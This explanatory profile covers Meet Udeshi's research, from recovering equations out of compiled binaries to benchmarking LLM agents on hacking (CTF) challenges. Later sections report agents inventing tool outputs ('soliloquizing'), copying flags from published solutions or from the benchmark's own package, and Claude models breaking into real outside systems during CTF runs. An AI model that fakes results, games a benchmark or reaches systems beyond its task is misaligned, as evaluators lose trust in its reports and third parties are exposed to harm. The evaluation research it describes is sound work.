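# Meet Udeshi: from embedded-systems security to testing AI agents on hacking challenges

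## Education, compiler work and research on embedded systems, 2014–2024

Meet Udeshi is a doctoral researcher in computer security at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school. He studies the security of embedded systems, the small computers inside other equipment, and how well large language models (LLMs) can hack. He helped build NYU CTF Bench, a public set of hacking challenges for testing LLMs, and EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, two programs that attempt such challenges. Earlier in his doctorate, he wrote software that recovers mathematical formulas from compiled programs, and it exposed an error in a temperature-control tool from the Linux kernel project.

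Programmers write software as readable source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the form that a processor runs. Variable names and the layout of formulas mostly disappear during translation. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its binary. Analysts do this when the source code is lost or secret, or when they suspect that someone has altered the program.

A cyber-physical system uses computers to sense and control physical equipment, such as a power grid or a drone, so an attack on one can cause physical damage. In *REMaQE*, Udeshi, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) cite the Stuxnet malware, which changed the motor frequencies of centrifuges at a nuclear facility, and the BlackEnergy attack on Ukraine's power grid, which opened several breakers at once and caused an outage.

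An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop. The model outputs a command, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to generate its next step. Capture the flag (CTF) is a security contest in which organisers hide a secret string, the flag, inside a deliberately insecure program or file, and contestants solve the challenge by finding it. Udeshi told NYU Tandon that CTFs differ from the problems people face in real security work but are "very good simulations".

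Udeshi studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay from July 2014 to June 2019 and earned joint bachelor's and master's degrees. According to his personal site, *Meet Udeshi*, he belonged to Virendra Singh's laboratory for computer architecture and dependable systems, and for his master's thesis he designed a denial-of-service attack on the memory prefetcher. A prefetcher is a circuit that predicts which data a program will need next and loads it early, so that the processor spends less time waiting for memory. A denial-of-service attack makes something useless to those who rely on it, and an attack of this kind on a prefetcher would probably slow programs down.

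He then worked for the chip company Qualcomm in Bengaluru. His NYU staff profile, *Meet Udeshi*, describes him as a compiler engineer for the team working on AI hardware accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning. Udeshi gives his title as senior engineer and the product as the Cloud AI100. In September 2022 he started a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at NYU Tandon, advised by Farshad Khorrami and Ramesh Karri, who chairs the department. Both advisors are co-authors on the projects below, as is Prashanth Krishnamurthy, a senior research scientist there.

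### Getting the equation back out of a binary

One of Udeshi's first doctoral projects was REMaQE, short for "reverse engineering math equations from executables", which recovers the formulas that a compiler has turned into machine code. The software in a drone or a factory controller repeats a few small calculations, and an engineer checking it for tampering needs to see them. Decompilers such as Ghidra can turn a binary back into something like C code, but they leave the formula scattered among memory addresses and jumps. Udeshi wrote REMaQE with Krishnamurthy, Karri, Khorrami and Hammond Pearce of the University of New South Wales. The preprint came out in 2023, and the journal version appeared in *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems* in November 2024.

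REMaQE's main technique is symbolic execution, an older method that the team took from an existing framework, Angr. An emulator runs the program on symbols instead of numbers. For example, a function might double its input and cap the result at 100. An analyst who ran it on 30 would get 60 and learn very little about the function. When the emulator runs it on the symbol x, it reaches a test of whether 2x is greater than 100. The answer depends on x, so the emulator follows both branches and records the condition for each. When the function ends, the emulator merges the results into one expression, which equals 100 if 2x is greater than 100 and 2x otherwise.

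On a real binary, REMaQE first has to find the inputs and outputs, because the machine code does not label them. The analyst picks a function, and REMaQE makes a trial run and logs every read and write. A storage location that the function reads before writing to it is an input, and any location it writes to is an output, so one location can be both. A location that it only reads, and that already holds a value in the binary, is a constant. The locations can be registers (slots inside the processor), the stack (a function's working memory), global memory, or memory reached through a pointer. PERFUME, the closest earlier tool, could handle only registers, so it could not analyze C++ classes and much other real code.

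REMaQE then runs the function again with a symbol in each input and collects the resulting expression for each output. These expressions are correct but nearly unreadable because they preserve every bit operation that the processor uses to compare two numbers. In the last stage, REMaQE rewrites each comparison in terms of "less than" and "equal to", shrinks the resulting logic with a standard method called the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, and puts the comparisons back. For example, "x < y and y ≥ x" becomes "x < y". Sympy, an algebra library, simplifies what remains.

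For the test, the team generated 3,137 random equations, implemented each in both C and Simulink (a program for designing controllers as block diagrams), and compiled both versions at four levels of optimisation. This produced 25,096 binaries for 32-bit ARM processors. REMaQE recovered a correct equation from every one, taking 0.48 seconds on average and about two seconds at most. In 12,032 cases the result had the same structure as the original, and in another 12,525 it was algebraically equivalent. For 533 more, the team relied on the two equations giving the same numbers, within a small tolerance. The remaining six failed all these checks, and the team confirmed by hand that they were correct. In the one printed example of these failures, the compiler had stored the inverse of a constant as a separate rounded number, and the rounding pushed the difference past the tolerance.

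The perfect score came from a narrow test. Udeshi and colleagues generated the dataset themselves, the equations had one or two inputs and a single output, and nobody had tried to disguise the binaries. Malware writers often disguise theirs, a problem the paper leaves out of scope. Recursion and function pointers also cause trouble, because the number of paths to follow explodes. A matrix multiplication comes out as a long string of separate sums and products.

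Trials on real software were few but encouraging. REMaQE recovered the equations of two functions in ArduPilot, an autopilot for drones. One was part of a Kalman filter, a method for estimating position and velocity from noisy measurements, though the authors concede that an analyst could not tell this from the five equations alone. REMaQE also recovered the full control formula and the three tuning constants from a controller built on OpenPLC, a platform for industrial control. The most informative trial was on a Linux tool, where the equation was wrong.

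### The bug in tmon

The tool, tmon, monitors a computer's temperature and can test its cooling. It contains a PID controller, a common kind of feedback loop with three terms: proportional, integral and derivative. At each step, tmon's version adds a correction to its previous output. The proportional term depends on how much the temperature has changed since the last reading. The integral term depends on how far the temperature is from its target. The derivative term depends on whether the change is speeding up or slowing down, so it needs three readings: the current one (x0), the one before (x6) and the one before that (x7). The odd numbering is REMaQE's, which had no variable names to go on. The change in the change is

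(x0 − x6) − (x6 − x7) = x0 − 2x6 + x7.

After each step, the program should move the previous reading into the older slot and then store the current reading where the previous one was. The code in tmon does this in the wrong order. It first overwrites the previous reading with the current one, then copies that same number into the older slot. Both slots now hold the same temperature, so at the next step x7 equals x6 and the expression reduces to x0 − x6.

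For readings of 50, 52 and 55 degrees, the temperature rises by 2 and then by 3, so the correct value is 55 − 104 + 50 = 1. But tmon replaces the 50 with a second 52 and gets 55 − 104 + 52 = 3.

Udeshi and colleagues worked from a prebuilt binary in Alpine Linux, without using the source code. The equations REMaQE returned for the two storage slots were identical, which revealed the error. An earlier tool, MISMO, had flagged tmon's formula as unusual because of how it multiplies its constants, but had missed the faulty update.

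The paper describes the error as degrading a three-point approximation to a two-point one, which may understate the problem. The proportional term already uses the difference x0 − x6, so the controller loses its derivative action altogether and gains a little extra proportional action. The amounts are small, though. With the constants in the source file and one second between readings, the example above gives a derivative term of about −0.21 instead of the correct −0.07, next to a proportional term of −1.08. The error still works well as a demonstration because, as the paper points out, malware could make the same change by swapping a few instructions.

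The fix is to swap two lines. Udeshi sent the patch, *tools/thermal* (2023), to a Linux mailing list on 22 August. He wrote that the bug made the controller noisier and less accurate, without giving measurements, and traced it to the change that first introduced tmon. He later asked the responsible maintainer, Daniel Lezcano, whether the patch was under review, and apologised for being new to the procedure. The archive still lists the patch as "New". More than two years later, *pid.c*, the controller file by Jacob Pan of Intel, still had the two lines in the old order in Debian's package of Linux 6.17.7, so the maintainers had evidently not accepted the patch by that version.

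### A neural network for the same task, and a network card as witness

REMaQE has to run each function in an emulator, and adapting such a tool to a new type of processor takes engineering work. The same five authors tried another approach in *REMEND*, which *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* published in 2025. REMEND converts the binary into a list of processor instructions without executing the function. A transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, then translates the list into an equation. The network is tiny by language-model standards, with at most 12 million parameters.

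A single trained model got 89.8% to 92.4% of equations right on a synthetic test covering three processor families, three levels of optimisation and two programming languages, taking 0.132 seconds per function. Although it was trained on synthetic data, its accuracy on functions from open-source programs was 8% higher than that of earlier neural decompilers. But its wrong equations can look as plausible as its right ones. REMaQE derives equations by steps that preserve their meaning, so an analyst looking for a subtle change like the one in tmon would have good reason to prefer it wherever it runs.

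Udeshi's other project of this period addressed a different problem, that the computer under investigation may report false information. A rootkit is malware that embeds itself in the operating system and hides its own files, processes and network connections. Security software on the same machine relies on the operating system for information about the machine's activity, so it receives falsified data. With Krishnamurthy, Karri and Khorrami, Udeshi moved the measurement to the network card, which has its own processor and cannot easily be altered by the operating system.

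*Real-Time Multi-Modal Subcomponent-Level Measurements for Trustworthy System Monitoring and Malware Detection* (Khorrami, Karri and Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes how the card works as part of a larger test bench. The team rewrote the card's firmware, its built-in software, to count the packets and bytes going in and out for each port and each internet address. Before sending the counts, the card encrypts them and adds a code that reveals tampering and a timestamp that stops an attacker from replaying old counts. It can send them directly to another computer. In tests, the encryption had almost no effect on speed. When the team ran Reptile, a remote-access tool with a rootkit, its traffic was invisible from the host computer but appeared in the card's counts.

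The same paper compares the card with the processor's built-in activity counters and power readings on 39 malware samples. The counters revealed 30 of them, the card 19 and the power readings 16. All 39 showed up in at least one source, and nine were caught by the card alone. But the test included only samples with visible activity, so these figures are not a detection rate. The team read the processor's counters through the host's own software, which a rootkit might corrupt.

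## The first benchmark of hacking challenges, 2024

Udeshi's colleagues at NYU were testing language models on CTF challenges before he joined them. The work began at CSAW, NYU's annual student cybersecurity competition, which in 2023 held a side contest for teams that had to get their solutions from a chatbot. Every team used ChatGPT, and the most successful one solved 12 of 26 challenges. In February 2024, *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges*, by Shao, Chen and colleagues, described a program that gave a model a challenge and some tools and let it work alone. With ten runs at each challenge, GPT-4 also solved 12, GPT-3.5 solved six, and Mixtral, a model with downloadable weights, solved five.

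Udeshi was not one of that study's seven authors, although his advisor Karri was. All seven also worked on *NYU CTF Bench* by Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), which came out in June, along with six new co-authors: Udeshi, Khorrami, Krishnamurthy, Haoran Xi, Kimberly Milner and Max Yin. Four of the 13 share first authorship equally: Minghao Shao, Sofija Jancheska, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Udeshi, the only one of the four who had not co-written the earlier study. The paper later appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

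Shao is a doctoral student whose advisors, according to NYU Tandon, are Karri and Muhammad Shafique, a professor of computer engineering at NYU Abu Dhabi. Shafique and Siddharth Garg of NYU co-wrote both papers, but neither is Udeshi's advisor. The benchmark paper gives Udeshi equal credit but does not describe each author's work, so Udeshi's specific contribution is unclear.

Udeshi does not appear to have explained publicly why he moved into this field, though he told NYU Tandon that an agent able to solve CTFs has "substantial cybersecurity skills" that carry over to other tasks. His earlier work on reverse engineering may have led him there, judging by the overlap between the projects. About a quarter of the benchmark's challenges are reverse-engineering problems, and the tools the paper recommends for them include Ghidra and Angr, which REMaQE is built on. Khorrami and Krishnamurthy,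 who had worked on REMaQE with him, joined the project at the same time.

### Rebuilding old contests

NYU CTF Bench followed a similar collection from 2023, InterCode-CTF, which had 100 problems from another competition, picoCTF. The NYU team wanted a larger public set, along with a program that could attempt it without human help. Shao and colleagues chose CTF challenges because a solver has to reason through several steps and act on a real computer, which makes them a stronger test than a multiple-choice exam. Marking is also easy, since a program only has to compare the submitted flag with the right one. The team added that developers could use this automatic check to train models, by letting them try a challenge repeatedly and rewarding success.

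The team built the benchmark from the archive of CSAW challenges, which people had written by hand for past contests. The paper gives the archive's size as 568 challenges in one place and 567 in another, while the team's conference slides give 528. The team got 200 of the challenges working again, all from 2017 to 2023.

Much of the work was getting old software to run. A challenge from 2017 may depend on versions of programs that can no longer be installed on a modern computer, so the team put each challenge that needs a server into a Docker container, an isolated package containing a program and everything it needs to run. They checked by hand that each challenge was still solvable, that the servers accepted connections, and that no files had gone missing since the contest.

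Each challenge also has a small data file with its name, its description, the list of files that contestants received, the address of any server and the flag. The testing program gives the model all of these details except the flag. The public collection also includes the source code for researchers to consult, but the model gets only what a contestant would have had.

The testing program is the baseline agent, against which later agents are compared. Its opening instructions tell the model that it is a skilled security professional and a top CTF player, and then describe the challenge. The model can call six tools, all carried over from the February study:

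- run a command in a Linux container stocked with debuggers, compilers and similar software
- create a file
- disassemble a binary, which lists its processor instructions
- decompile a binary with Ghidra
- check whether a flag is correct
- give up

The agent offers the disassembler and decompiler only for binary exploitation and reverse engineering challenges, because models that had them for other challenges tried to decompile Python scripts. The researchers added the last tool to save money, after models kept repeating in different words that they could make no further progress.

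### Ten flags out of 200

The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Mixtral and LLaMA 3. Each model had five attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough. The paper gives the results as percentages for each category, which convert to these counts:

| Category | What the solver does | Challenges | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | breaks a flawed cipher or protocol | 52 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
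| Reverse engineering | works out what a binary does | 51 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Binary exploitation | makes a faulty program misbehave | 39 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Miscellaneous | varies, for example mobile apps | 24 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Web | exploits a flaw in a website | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forensics | recovers hidden or damaged data | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-4 solved the most challenges, at 5%. Mixtral and LLaMA solved none, and the paper classes all their failures as wrong answers. The other three models often gave up, including in 38% of GPT-4's failures and 53% of Claude 3's.

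Mixtral's score of zero is odd because the model had solved five challenges in February, all from the 2023 qualifying round, and the new set contains 22 challenges from that round. Neither Mixtral nor LLaMA could call tools natively, so the agent had to translate between their text and its own format. The translation may have gone wrong in the new version, in which case the zeros would be due to the set-up as much as the models.

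Luck also mattered, so a score on this benchmark means little without the number of attempts. In a closer study of one web challenge, Smug Dino, GPT-4 found the flag in 47% of its runs, so its chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.53⁵, or about 96%. For a challenge that a model solves one time in ten, the chance is 41% with five attempts and 65% with ten.

No model refused a challenge on ethical grounds. Shao and colleagues took this as a sign that models understand the educational purpose of CTFs, but acknowledged that people could misuse this willingness to help. The agent's instructions described the task as a CTF, so the models may just have accepted that description. In the February study, ChatGPT sometimes declined to help the student teams until they explained that the exercise was harmless.

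### Did a model beat the human teams?

The paper also compares the models' scores with those of the people who entered CSAW in 2022 and 2023. Harder challenges earn more points, up to 500 each.

| Event | Teams | Human mean | Human median | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 qualifier | 884 | 852 | 884 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 2022 final | 53 | 1,773 | 1,321 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
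| 2023 qualifier | 1,176 | 587 | 225 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 final | 51 | 1,433 | 945 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper emphasises the 2022 final, where Claude 3 beat the median team, and concludes that the model can sometimes exceed average human performance. But its score there was below the mean, and it scored nothing in either 2023 event. The 2022 result also rests on very few challenges. Three solved challenges worth 500 points each would account for the whole score, and with only two, Claude 3 would have fallen below the median.

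The comparison may also be unfair to the models. The human scores for the 2022 final cover 26 challenges, but the benchmark includes only 11 from that event. If the models attempted only those 11, as the description of the experiment implies, the people could earn far more points.

GPT-4's result in the 2023 qualifier casts more doubt on the figures. In February the same group had reported a score of 1,319 points for it, which would have placed it 135th among the 1,176 teams. In June they reported 300, with the same human averages. Halving the number of attempts from ten to five would explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it. Shao and colleagues attributed the variation in scores to the difficulty of the tasks and randomness in the models' output, and did not address the earlier figure. Their appendix also includes a solution to a 2023 challenge, an Android app, that no model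 solved according to the tables. It presumably comes from a different run. The human comparison is best read as a sign that these models could sometimes match a typical student team.

More recent agents do much better against people. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found in one study that people with AI help almost never solved the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to agents running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which solved each one in under an hour. These were RAND's own challenges, so the result cannot be compared directly with the CSAW scores.

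### Public answers and broken challenges

Shao and colleagues named two main limits of their collection. All the challenges come from one competition series, and the categories are uneven, with 52 challenges in cryptography but only 15 in forensics. They also left out incident response, in which contestants investigate a simulated attack, because those challenges were harder to validate.

Another weakness is that contestants publish their solutions after a contest, so a model may have seen them in training or may find them online. The NYU team checked 31 transcripts of Smug Dino and found no reference to the public solutions, but the 2024 baseline agent had no search tool. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, added web search to D-CIPHER, a later agent from Udeshi's group, and its solve rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 63 cases in which the agent copied a flag from an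 outside source and eight in which it followed a published solution. In one case it installed the benchmark's Python package and read the flag from there.

Even with search switched off, a model may remember old solutions. Lee and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, told the ordinary version of the agent to rely on its own reasoning rather than prior knowledge of the challenge. Across two models, the solve rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. They also entered agents in five live contests in 2025, where the challenges were new. The agents solved 6.3% of those challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. Recall of old solutions probably explains some of the gap, though the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate it from differences in difficulty. They also found 26 challenges that needed changes despite NYU's manual checks, some because files were missing and others because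 the local set-up did not work.

### Scores in 2026

Running the old agent with a newer model gives the clearest measure of progress. Fan, Li and colleagues did this in *CyberEvolver* in May 2026, using Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The old agent solved 35.4% of 192 challenges in up to four attempts, about seven times GPT-4's rate in 2024. Most of that gain must come from the model, including any published solutions it memorized. The team's own agent, which revises its instructions and tools after each failure, solved 54.7% with the same model in up to 16 attempts.

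Claude 4.5 Opus appears to have the highest published score on all 200 challenges, at 59%, or 118 flags. It was one of ten models that Merves, Conaway and colleagues (2026) tested with an extended version of D-CIPHER in *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*. Gemini 3 Pro came second with 52%. Part of the improvement since 2024 came from the software around the models. Replacing Ubuntu, the operating system in the original agent's container, with Kali Linux and more than 100 security tools added 9.5 percentage points.

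Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025, so newer models would probably score higher. In August 2026, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* reported a median of 86% for six models on CTFTiny, a smaller set of 50 challenges from the NYU group.

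## EnIGMA, D-CIPHER and the grading of agents, 2024–2026

Security analysts do much of their work in interactive tools such as debuggers, which pause a running program, show what is in its memory and wait for the next instruction. The baseline agent could not use a debugger properly because it ran every command separately. EnIGMA, an agent that appeared in September 2024, was an attempt to fix this. Talor Abramovich of Tel Aviv University is the first of its 16 authors and Udeshi is the second. Their co-authors include researchers from NYU, Princeton and Stanford.

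The team started with SWE-agent, an existing agent for software engineering, and gave it text interfaces to security tools. Udeshi told NYU Tandon in July 2025 that language models "process text only", whereas people operate many of these tools through windows and buttons. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), the interfaces also keep a session open between the model's turns, so the model can send a debugger one instruction, read the reply and decide on the next. If the output is very long, another call to a model summarises it.

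The team tested EnIGMA on 390 challenges from four collections: NYU CTF Bench, InterCode-CTF, Cybench (40 professional-level challenges) and a set of 50 from the training site HackTheBox. NYU Tandon announced that EnIGMA had solved more than three times as many challenges as earlier agents. On NYU CTF Bench it found 27 flags (13.5%) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with ten for the baseline agent with GPT-4 a few months before, but that comparison changes both the model and the agent. The interactive tools may have helped less than the worked examples in the prompt. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* puts the tools' contribution at 2.1% and that of the examples at 6.2%.

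The researchers also noticed that models sometimes wrote the output they expected from a tool without calling it, then carried on as if the output were real. They called this "soliloquizing". It probably happens because an agent's transcript alternates between commands and outputs, and a language model can continue that pattern by itself. Solve rates do not reveal the problem because they record only whether the agent produced the right flag.

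### A plain agent scores 95%

In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research questioned in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* whether agents needed such elaborate tools. Their agent had plenty of ordinary security software but no interactive tools. It wrote a thought before each command and used a stronger model to make a plan partway through. It solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks (95%), against EnIGMA's 72 of 100.

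The two percentages are not directly comparable, partly because the plain agent had five attempts at each task. In the same study, GPT-4 with a more basic agent solved 40 tasks with one attempt at each and 53 with ten. The team also left out 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. Counting all 15 as failures would lower the plain agent's score to 81%, still ahead of EnIGMA. If all of EnIGMA's 72 solutions were among the other 85 tasks, its score on those would be 85%. Memorised answers may also have helped the Palisade agents, since they occasionally submitted the flag of a different task.

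Even so, a simple agent could do very well on easy challenges. The InterCode-CTF challenges are at high-school level, and the simple agent often needed only one or two turns. Turtayev and colleagues did not test the agent on the harder CSAW challenges, where a working debugger should matter more.

### D-CIPHER divides the work

Udeshi's next system, D-CIPHER, also did not use the interactive tools. In *D-CIPHER*, Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) instead split the work among several agents, as a human CTF team would. They argued that a single agent fills its context (the limited amount of text a model can process at once) with failed attempts and irrelevant output, and then loses track of the problem. Udeshi is listed first of the 12 authors and shares equal credit with Minghao Shao and Haoran Xi.

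The Auto-prompter goes first. It receives the challenge details, explores the files for up to five rounds and writes instructions for solving the challenge. The Planner starts from those instructions. It can run commands to look around but cannot create files or use the decompiler, which keeps it from trying to solve the challenge alone. Instead, it hands out tasks one at a time.

Each task goes to a new Executor, which gets a description of the challenge and the task but none of the earlier Executors' history. An Executor can run for up to 100 rounds, writing scripts and using Ghidra. It sees its own earlier reasoning but only its last five commands and their outputs. When it finishes, it returns a summary, and the Planner sees nothing else of its work. The Planner then revises its plan and hands out the next task, for up to 30 rounds. All the agents work in the same container, so later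 Executors can use files that earlier ones created.

A run ends when the Planner submits the right flag, gives up or runs out of rounds, or when the agents' combined model fees reach $3. Runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often ended at the $3 limit, whereas other models mostly gave up. A bigger budget might therefore have raised Claude's score, although successful runs tended to be shorter than failed ones.

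### Newer models or better design?

The team also reran the baseline agent with newer models, including the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but took EnIGMA's results from its paper. The table gives the solve rates with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, in brackets, the number of flags.

| Agent | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | HackTheBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, rerun | 13.0% (26) | 15.0% (6) | 38.0% (19) |
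| EnIGMA, as published | 13.5% (27) | 20.0% (8) | 26.0% (13) |
| D-CIPHER | 19.0% (38) | 22.5% (9) | 44.0% (22) |
| D-CIPHER without Auto-prompter | 22.0% (44) | 20.0% (8) | 44.0% (22) |
| D-CIPHER without Planner | 14.0% (28) | – | – |

With a newer model, the baseline agent came within one flag of EnIGMA on NYU CTF Bench and beat it by six on HackTheBox. EnIGMA probably ran on an earlier version of Claude, since Udeshi dated that research to about mid-2024. Much of EnIGMA's lead over previous agents therefore probably came from the model. Its tools may still have helped in some cases, since with GPT-4o it found 19 flags on NYU CTF Bench, while the rerun baseline found 12.

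D-CIPHER provides better evidence that design matters, because the team compared versions that used the same model. The full system found 12 more flags than the baseline, and removing the Planner eliminated most of that gain. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* attributes D-CIPHER's whole 5.5-point lead over EnIGMA to the three-agent design, but the evidence doesn't support that if the two systems ran on different versions of Claude. The model's strength also mattered. When the team used the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku for the Executors, D-CIPHER's score fell to 13.0%, the same as the baseline's.

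The headline figure in *D-CIPHER* is 22.0%, which comes from the version without the Auto-prompter, even though the paper presents the Auto-prompter as one of its two main innovations. The headline figure for Cybench, 22.5%, comes from the version with it. On NYU CTF Bench the two versions differ by only six challenges. For a solve rate of 20% on 200 challenges, the rough standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 0.028,

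or 2.8 percentage points, so a gap of three points could easily be chance. By the same rough method, the full system's lead of six points over the baseline is about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference. That calculation treats the two results as independent, although both agents attempted the same challenges.

Removing the Auto-prompter raised the number of binary exploitation flags from five to 11, which accounted for the entire net gain. Udeshi and colleagues examined five challenges in this category that D-CIPHER solved only without the Auto-prompter. In one, the Auto-prompter misdirected the other agents because of a misleading detail. In two, it learned too little from the files to write useful instructions. In the remaining two, its instructions were broadly right but the other agents still failed, which suggests that luck played a part.

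Dividing the work also caused failures. Executors cannot communicate directly, and in one cryptography challenge each new Executor had to re-examine files from the previous one, which eventually led to errors. EnIGMA solved that challenge by refining a single script. D-CIPHER solved a reverse-engineering challenge by analysing the binary in stages, while EnIGMA guessed at flags and failed. Some models running in D-CIPHER opened an interactive tool and then sent its commands to the ordinary command line, where they did not work, a problem that EnIGMA's interfaces were meant to solve.

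Lee and other outside researchers at KAIST later ran EnIGMA and D-CIPHER with three models on 180 of the NYU challenges. EnIGMA did better with every model, solving an average of 16.3% against D-CIPHER's 12.6%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER solved only 10.6% in up to three attempts, far below the 19.0% that its developers reported. The KAIST team had modified both agents to connect them to its own system, where D-CIPHER had more technical failures, which may explain part of the gap. The teams also scored the agents differently. Udeshi's team counted a challenge as solved if the flag appeared anywhere in the agents' transcripts, whereas the KAIST team required an agent to submit it.

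Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran several agents on 17 new challenges written for a university contest, with up to three attempts at each. NYU's baseline agent and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, each solved three when using Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, the NYU agent solved seven and Claude Code solved 11, so the choice between these agents affected the score only with the stronger model.

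Tang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to tools. Claude Code can install software as needed and work directly in the terminal. The NYU agent failed both web challenges, mainly because it could not maintain an interactive session. This supports the original idea behind EnIGMA, although a general-purpose coding agent now works interactively without a special interface for each security tool.

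### Grading more than the flag

A solve rate gives no credit for an attempt that nearly works. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, tried to grade the whole attempt. Udeshi is fifth of the paper's 12 authors. Their grader, CTFJudge, is a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It summarises the agent's attempt and a human-written solution as sequences of steps, compares them, and grades the attempt on six points:

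- understanding of the vulnerability
- thoroughness of the initial investigation
- method of attack
- technical accuracy
- efficiency
- ability to adapt

The CTF Competency Index combines the six grades, F₁ to F₆, into a weighted average:

CCI = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₆F₆,

where the weights add up to 1. The team weighted all six equally, so each counts for one sixth.

To keep the experiments cheap, the team also assembled CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. They avoided challenges that were trivial or nearly impossible, measuring difficulty by how many of 12 earlier versions of D-CIPHER and CRAKEN, a related NYU agent, had solved each one. D-CIPHER had failed to solve most of the full benchmark, so CTFTiny is probably easier on average, and its scores are not comparable with those for all 200 challenges.

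Claude 4 Sonnet, running in D-CIPHER, solved 38 of the 50 challenges and also scored highest on the index. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 24, but Pro got the higher index score because its attempts were more methodical. Failed attempts scored about as well as successful ones on investigation and on understanding the vulnerability, but much worse on method of attack, efficiency and adaptability. This suggests that models often found the weakness but could not exploit it. However, CTFJudge most often attributed failure to a lack of knowledge, which does not fit this explanation very well.

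The index needs more validation before anyone relies on it to rank models. Shao and colleagues do not report a comparison with human graders, and CTFJudge has only one reference solution for each challenge, so it may mark down a valid alternative. Their advice on settings is also weakly supported. They recommend high temperature, which makes a model's output more random, for strong models such as Claude 4 Sonnet. But the default settings gave the best result, 38, in all three series of tests, which varied temperature and two other settings. That result appears to come from the same run each time, so one lucky run could explain all three peaks.

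### Where the flags came from

Another paper from the group, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examines attempts that succeed without any visible hacking. Udeshi is sixth of its 11 authors. The team ran D-CIPHER with six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four collections, with the same $3 limit. The agents obtained 1,056 flags in 1,435 attempts.

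The team's auditing program, CTF-ABACUS, puts all the agents' steps in chronological order. It finds where the flag first appears, and a language model identifies the first real attack on the target. If the attack came before the flag, the program counts the flag as backed by an attack. Human reviewers examine flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning. Security researchers judged 92 cases without seeing the program's classifications. They agreed with 93.5% of the solves it had classified as genuine and 86.7% of the cases where it had found no attack.

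An executed attack backed 72.9% of the flags. For another 10.9%, the model worked out the flag in its reasoning, and reviewers confirmed the derivation. The remaining 16.2%, or 171 flags, had neither kind of support. Of these, 151 were exposed, so an agent could read them without an attack, and 17 involved memory or an outside source. In one attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the file it needed, but it described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the correct flag. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target and found the flag in the organisers' public solution.

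Counting only flags backed by an attack lowers each model's score by 17 to 23 percentage points and changes the ranking. The effect varies more between collections than between models. The share of flags not backed by an attack was 8.6% on CTFTiny and 31.0% on Cybench.

Agents may have cheated in fewer than a sixth of their successes, since an exposed flag may result from a flaw in the challenge, and the team concedes that on very simple challenges even a person cannot always tell a proper solution from a shortcut. However, the 17 cases of recall or lookup probably understate the role of memory, because a model that remembers a published method and then carries it out would be counted as making a genuine attack. This could be one reason why Lee and colleagues found a much larger effect when they told agents not to use prior knowledge.

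### Simulations and real systems

Udeshi called CTFs "very good simulations" but "not true cybersecurity problems". He also told NYU Tandon in July 2025 that the skills carry over, for example to finding weaknesses in real systems, where an agent could "try hundreds of different approaches".

CTFs leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* points out that contestants know which machine to attack and that it has a flaw, and that nobody is defending it. The survey cites an evaluation in which agents averaged 0.41 on the separate stages of an attack, but fully autonomous agents completed fewer than 6% of attacks from start to finish. In another evaluation, no agent got past a web firewall. Given these results, "very good" seems too generous a description of CTFs, at least as simulations of a complete attack.

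They do not refute Udeshi's claim about individual skills, which has stronger support. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems while attempting CTF challenges, after a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

If the skills carry over, attackers can use them too. The EnIGMA researchers acknowledged in the 2025 announcement that their agent could help people fix vulnerabilities or exploit them, and they told Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI about their results. The ethics section of *D-CIPHER* calls for better education, policy and oversight but proposes no specific safeguards for the agent, whose code is public. Udeshi addressed misuse more directly in Ransomware 3.0, a project on malware that uses language models.

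## Malware, software updates and student contests, 2025–2026

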